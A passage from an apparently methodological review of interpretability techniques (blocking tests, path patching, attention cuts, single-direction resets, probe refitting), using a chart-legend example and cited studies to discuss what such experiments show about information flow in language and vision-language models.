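| Content | The series name's state holds Vije's colour | Donors that differ in colour, place in the legend and bar height |
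| Ordinary use | The model takes this route when nobody edits its states | Tests that start from unedited runs, on varied prompts |

Runs 2 and 3 directly measure dependence for the layers, positions and charts tested. To conclude that information passed from the legend to the series name, we also need to know that restoring the legend changed the series name's state, which any drop in R confirms, and that later layers weren't merely reacting to the mismatch between a restored legend and an unrestored series name. A positive insertion effect makes such a reaction less likely, although run 5 also contains a mismatch. A blocking test alone doesn't show what information the state carries or whether the model ordinarily uses it.

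### How far the wording can go

Niu and colleagues mostly limit their claims to dependence. They write that the effect of restoring the legend is "selectively sensitive" to the series name's states among the locations they tested, and that their findings together suggest a causal role for those states. Apart from the warning about their restoration curves, they do not mention information transfer. Mohapatra and Bassett write that later activations "support" the effects of the edited facts. Neither description makes a claim about what the later states contain.

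Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that other interpretability work is less careful. They use Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which separates associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened to the same input. One of their examples is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If changing some activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can claim that the intervention works under the tested conditions, but not that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work on new kinds of attack.

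A blocking test is at the intervention level of this ladder, but it also answers some questions about single inputs, because the experimenter can rerun the same chart with one state changed. The more serious limit is that the available experiments cannot distinguish between some hypotheses. Joshi and colleagues call a set of such hypotheses an equivalence class. They compare it to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, someone who can only reset the whole state cannot distinguish "the state holds the colour" from "the state holds the place of the legend entry".

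### Content or a pointer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a mechanism that illustrates this ambiguity. They studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about what characters in short stories believe. The model copies a reference to two places. One copy, the *address*, sits at an earlier token next to the *payload*, which is the information the model may need. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token and indicates where the payload is without containing it. Attention at the later token matches the pointer to the address and brings over the payload.

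Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The references in these stories encode order of appearance, so the pointer to "coffee" effectively means "second drink".

In a hypothetical blocking test, restoring an earlier state changes the answer from coffee to beer. In a middle layer, this changes the last token's state from "second drink" to "first drink". Resetting that state makes attention retrieve coffee again, so the effect disappears. In a late layer, the same token's state changes from "coffee" to "beer", and resetting it also removes the effect. The blocked share is 100 per cent in both cases, although the middle-layer state represents only which drink to retrieve, while the late-layer state represents the drink itself.

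To tell the two apart, Prakash and colleagues used a second story that reversed the order of the characters and objects and introduced new drinks. In this version, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the last token's state from the second story into the first:

| What the copied state holds | Answer in the first story |
|---|---|
| The drink itself | Tea |
| A pointer to the first drink | Beer |
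| Nothing that affects the answer | Coffee |

Copying the state at layers 34 to 52 made the model answer beer. Beer is not the right answer in either story, so this is strong evidence that the state held a pointer. Copying the state beyond layer 56 made the model answer tea in all 80 cases. The same token therefore held a pointer at the earlier layers and the drink itself at the later ones, and the model fetched the drink between layers 52 and 56.

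Pointers can also hide a source effect. In other stories, a sentence states whether one character can see what the other does. Prakash and colleagues changed the answer by copying the states of that sentence at layers 10 to 23, or the states of the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, copying either set of states alone did not work, but copying both did. They explain that the sentence holds the address, the later tokens hold the pointer, and attention fails unless the two match. A blocking test that restored only one set of states in these layers would show no effect to block.

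In another experiment, holding a state fixed created an effect. The tokens for characters and objects supply both the addresses and the pointers. Swapping the order information at these tokens changes both together, so they still match and the answer stays the same. When the researchers also froze the states at the drink tokens, the addresses kept their old values and the answer switched to the other drink. Changing a source alone may therefore have no effect because the source feeds two routes whose changes cancel.

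### Giving the legend test more possible answers

In the legend example, the experimenter can begin with run 5. If R rises, the series name's new state can change the answer without input from the restored legend. But the original and swapped charts have the same bars, so R could rise whether that state held the number 35, the colour blue or the position of Vije's entry in the legend.

A donor that differs in all three respects can separate these possibilities. Suppose the receiver chart has three series, and at Bebe the blue, orange and green bars reach 35, 20 and 10. The legend lists the colours in that order, and Vije is the orange entry, so the right answer is 20. In the donor chart, Vije is the third entry, its colour is blue, and its bar at Bebe reaches 50. The experimenter copies the state at "Vije" from the donor run into the otherwise unedited receiver run:

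| What the state passes on | What the model then does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bar's value | Gives the value | 50 |
| The colour | Reads the receiver's blue bar | 35 |
| The place in the legend | Finds the third entry, which is green, and reads that bar | 10 |
| Nothing that changes the answer | Reads the orange bar | 20 |

The experimenter scores all four answers, as Niu and colleagues did when they combined bar heights and axis scales. Repeating the test with other colours, places and heights shows whether the answer changes to match the donor. If the model answered 35 regardless of the donor's colour, the insertion would only bias the model toward the blue bar.

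An answer of 10 would still be ambiguous if the bars are in the same order as the legend entries, because it could mean "third entry" or "third bar in the group". Only charts where the two orders differ would distinguish these readings. The result may also change with the layer, as it did for the drinks. Even an answer of 35 would show a kind of pointer, because the colour identifies which bar to read but doesn't contain the number. Whether a state holds content or a pointer therefore depends on which piece of information the experimenter asks about.

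### Who reads whom

None of these insertions shows which position uses the series name's state. The prompt continues with the category name and the instruction "Return only an integer", so the model could use that state at any of those words and pass the result to the last token. The series name's state might also receive the colour from an image token other than the legend entry.

An attention cut tests an individual link by subtracting infinity from the attention score, which makes the attention weight zero. With the legend restored, the experimenter can cut the series name's attention to the legend in all layers above the source. If R falls about as far as it does under a clamp on the series name, most of the signal probably arrives over that direct link. If R hardly falls, a third position may pass the signal on. Cutting the last token's attention to the series name tests the next link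 in the same way.

A cut also increases the remaining weights, because the weights must add up to 1. Suppose the last token gives weights of 0.5 to the series name, 0.3 to the image and 0.2 to everything else. Cutting the connection to the series name raises the image's weight to 0.6 and the weight on everything else to 0.4, so the last token takes in twice as much from the image as before.

Path patching is a less disruptive method. The experimenter leaves the series name's state alone but gives the last token the series name's keys and values from run 1, while all other positions read the current ones. The last token can still attend to the series name, but the keys and values it reads there don't include the effect of restoring the legend. For a full comparison with a clamp, the substitution has to cover every layer in which the last token could read the series name after the clamp begins.

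*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) compares patches with cuts on the prompt "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" Patching the question's subject recovered none of the change in the answer at any layer in either of two models, while patching the name recovered all of it until the late layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, cutting the answer position's attention to the subject had no effect, but cutting its attention to the name removed 59 per cent of what the context had added (interval 41 to 81 per cent). The cut to the name had this effect only when it covered the last group of five layers. Together, these results suggest that the answer position reads the name late, from its position in the prompt.

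The other model, Qwen3.5-2B, has layers that combine all past tokens into one running state, so there is no single link between two positions to cut. Patching a position still works, and a reset would too, but it is harder to find out which positions get information from which others.

### Setting a state or sending a value

Statisticians have formal accounts of the difference between a reset and a path patch. Gong and Zhu (2019), in *Info Intervention*, start from Pearl's *do* intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value. Their alternative leaves the variable unchanged and sends the chosen value to everything that depends on the variable. In their example about age and income, it is hard to say what setting someone's age to 32 would mean, but a company can easily be told that an applicant is 32.

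Let Z influence both a treatment T and an outcome Y. The two interventions then give

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{setting } T:\quad & T=\tilde t, && Y=f_Y(\tilde t, Z)\\
\text{sending } \tilde t:\quad & T=f_T(Z,\varepsilon_T), && Y=f_Y(\tilde t, Z).
\end{aligned}$$

The equation for Y is the same, so an experimenter who looks only at the outcome sees no difference. A difference appears when only some of the variable's readers receive the new value. In the legend example, suppose that reading the series name directly gives the last token 0.30 of the restored R, and that another 0.10 reaches it through the instruction words:

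| Edit, with the legend restored | Series name's own state | Last token reads | Instruction words read | Drop in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp | Run 1 | Run 1 | Run 1 | 0.40 |
| Run 1 values sent to all readers | Run 2 | Run 1 | Run 1 | 0.40 |
| Path patch to the last token | Run 2 | Run 1 | Run 2 | 0.30 |

Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, develops a version that sends noise along chosen links. He compares it to studies in which researchers change the name on a job application to suggest a different race, which changes the information that reaches the recruiter but not the applicant. Díaz measures how much a link matters by replacing what it carries with a random draw from the cause's distribution and comparing how the outcome relates to the cause with and without the noise.

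For the charts, the experimenter could give the last token the keys and values of "Vije" from randomly chosen charts, where Vije's colour varies. If the answer still depended on the legend as strongly as before, the link from "Vije" to the last token would contribute little. Averaging over many draws makes the result depend less on any one reset value, although each draw may create its own mismatch.

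Díaz's sharp null criterion requires a measure of mediation to be zero whenever no mechanism runs along the path. Some popular measures fail it. Resetting the candidate to its value from run 1 meets a similar requirement, but overwriting it with zeros does not.

Díaz uses "information" to mean how one variable depends on another along a link, which need not match its meaning in information theory. In this formal sense, a pointer counts as transferred information just as a colour or a number does. A researcher who has tested the links may therefore speak of information transfer, but readers will probably understand the phrase as a claim about content. It is clearer to name the links and say separately what is known about the content.

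### Resetting one direction of the state

A reset of the whole state undoes everything the source changed there. To test for one kind of information, the experimenter can reset only one direction. Let s be a vector of length 1, and let h₁ and h₂ be the candidate's states in runs 1 and 2. The new state is

$$h' = h_2 + \left[s\cdot(h_1-h_2)\right]s,$$

which has the value from run 1 along s and keeps the values from run 2 in all other directions. For the legend, s could be the average difference between states at "Vije" when Vije is blue and when it is orange, measured on separate charts. With more than two colours, one direction will usually not be enough.

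Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) exchanged values in this way in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* Their test prompts made a false claim, such as that grass is purple, with either high authority ("definitely") or low authority ("an unverified rumor"). They found a direction for authority using prompts with true claims. Then, at eight layers, they exchanged the values along that direction between matched prompts with false claims. The exchange closed 68 per cent of the difference in how often Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim, 56 per cent in a Llama model and 30 per cent in an OLMo model. Exchanging values along random directions had almost no effect.

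These percentages are the sum of the movement from both sides, so a complete exchange would be 200 per cent. On a scale like R, the average effects are about 34, 28 and 15 per cent.

The researchers also tested what the values had to contain. On questions about what objects are made of, they used values from the colour questions along a direction learned for materials, which closed 68 per cent of the gap. Average values for high or low authority worked at least as well as values from particular prompts (70 to 77 per cent). The direction therefore seems to carry a general level of authority and little that is specific to one claim. Swapping in individual and average values in a similar way could test whether the series name holds a general code for "blue" or something tied to one chart.

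A small effect from a one-direction reset is hard to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why with a state that holds the same value twice, h = (y, y). A probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a state, might use only the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y), so a new probe can still read y from the second. The answer does not change if later layers use the second coordinate, even though it depends on y, but it collapses if they use the first, even though y is still in the state.

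Jiang found the same problem in trained models. In a small transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, removing the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by almost a third, but a new probe fitted to the altered states still scored 100 per cent. Jiang then removed more directions until no linear probe could do better than chance. This reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71 and 89 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3 per cent.

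The same check is useful in a blocking test. After resetting one direction, the experimenter trains a new classifier to tell from the series name's state whether the restored legend made Vije blue or orange. If the classifier succeeds, the state still contains the colour information, so a small drop in R does not show that the model can answer without it at that position. Resetting the whole state avoids this problem because nothing from the restored legend remains there. Jiang's method detects only information that a linear probe can read, so the colour information could still be present even if the method does not find it.

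Resetting more directions brings a different risk, that the effect grows without being specific to the variable being tested. When Shih and colleagues swapped one, two, three and four directions in Qwen, the average effect rose from 33 to 69, 76 and 84 per cent of the full difference. But two directions fitted with shuffled authority labels did at least as well as the real pair in all 99 attempts, and four shuffled-label directions did at least as well as the real four in 66 of 99. The larger effects were therefore real but not specific to authority. A larger set of directions needs controls with the same number of directions, including some fitted to the same states with shuffled labels.

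A large effect from resetting one direction can also be misleading. According to Jiang, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that such edits can work through a hidden pathway.

### Which route the model ordinarily uses

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) ask whether the information needed for an answer reaches the last token directly from the image or through words in the question that have already received it. Their main model is Qwen3-VL-4B, and their tasks are recognising an object, giving the position of one object relative to another, and locating an object within the image.

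To find the route, they give the model opposing information. The model processes an image and a question, but the researchers overwrite the states of all the question's words, in every layer, with states from a run on a different image. The image states then support one answer and the text states another. In a separate experiment, they cut attention from the last token to the image, or from the question's words to the image:

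| Task | Images | Answers that follow the text states | Answers that follow the image states | Change in accuracy, last token cut off from image | Change in accuracy, question cut off from image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Simple shapes | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Recognition | Photos | 3.3% | 96.7% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relative position | Simple shapes | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0 | −10.5 |
| Relative position | Photos | 91.4% | 8.6% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
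| Location | Simple shapes | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Location | Photos | 89.9% | 10.1% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

The changes in accuracy are in percentage points. For recognition, the answer follows the image states almost every time, yet cutting the last token off from the image does not lower accuracy. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model normally reads the object directly from the image but can use the text instead if necessary. In another test, they replaced the image with noise and inserted text states from a run on the original image. The model still recognised every simple shape and 82 per cent of the objects in photos. So the text states contained the object's identity, although they hardly affected the answer when the image was available.

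A fallback of this kind would make the blocking effect of the series name too small, so it cannot explain a large effect. What an insertion shows also depends on the run that receives it. Inserting a state into a run on a noise image shows what the model can do with that state, while inserting it into a run on a valid but conflicting chart shows whether the state can override other evidence.

The opposing-information design has its own weakness because it records only whether the answer follows the image or the text. The answer could follow the image every time even if the text supplied a third of the evidence. Salazar and colleagues also patched single layers and found that text states had no effect on recognition, but they measured this with probabilities, which can hide a change in the logits, and limited the score to between 0 and 1. Their evidence for a mainly direct route is strong,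 but testing whether recognition relies entirely on that route requires a score based on logits or log-probabilities.

One extra run on the charts would bring the test closer to ordinary use. The experimenter processes the original chart and overwrites only the series name's state, using its state from the swapped chart. If R falls from 1 by about as much as it fell in the blocking test, the result does not depend on having patched the legend first. Overwriting the state is still an intervention, so later layers could compensate for it.

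The route can also change with the input. In the location task, the answer follows the image for simple shapes and usually the text for photos. In recognition, text states matter when the prompt lists the possible answers but not when the question is open. Mohapatra and Bassett found a related change in a small Falcon model, where they nudged one attention head and measured the response in later layers. Changing the question about the same graph raised that head's influence on one later head from 0.0107 to 0.0238 and reduced its influence on a later state from 0.0446 to 0.0346.

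Similarly, a model might rely more on the series name in a crowded newspaper chart than in the simple charts Niu and colleagues used.
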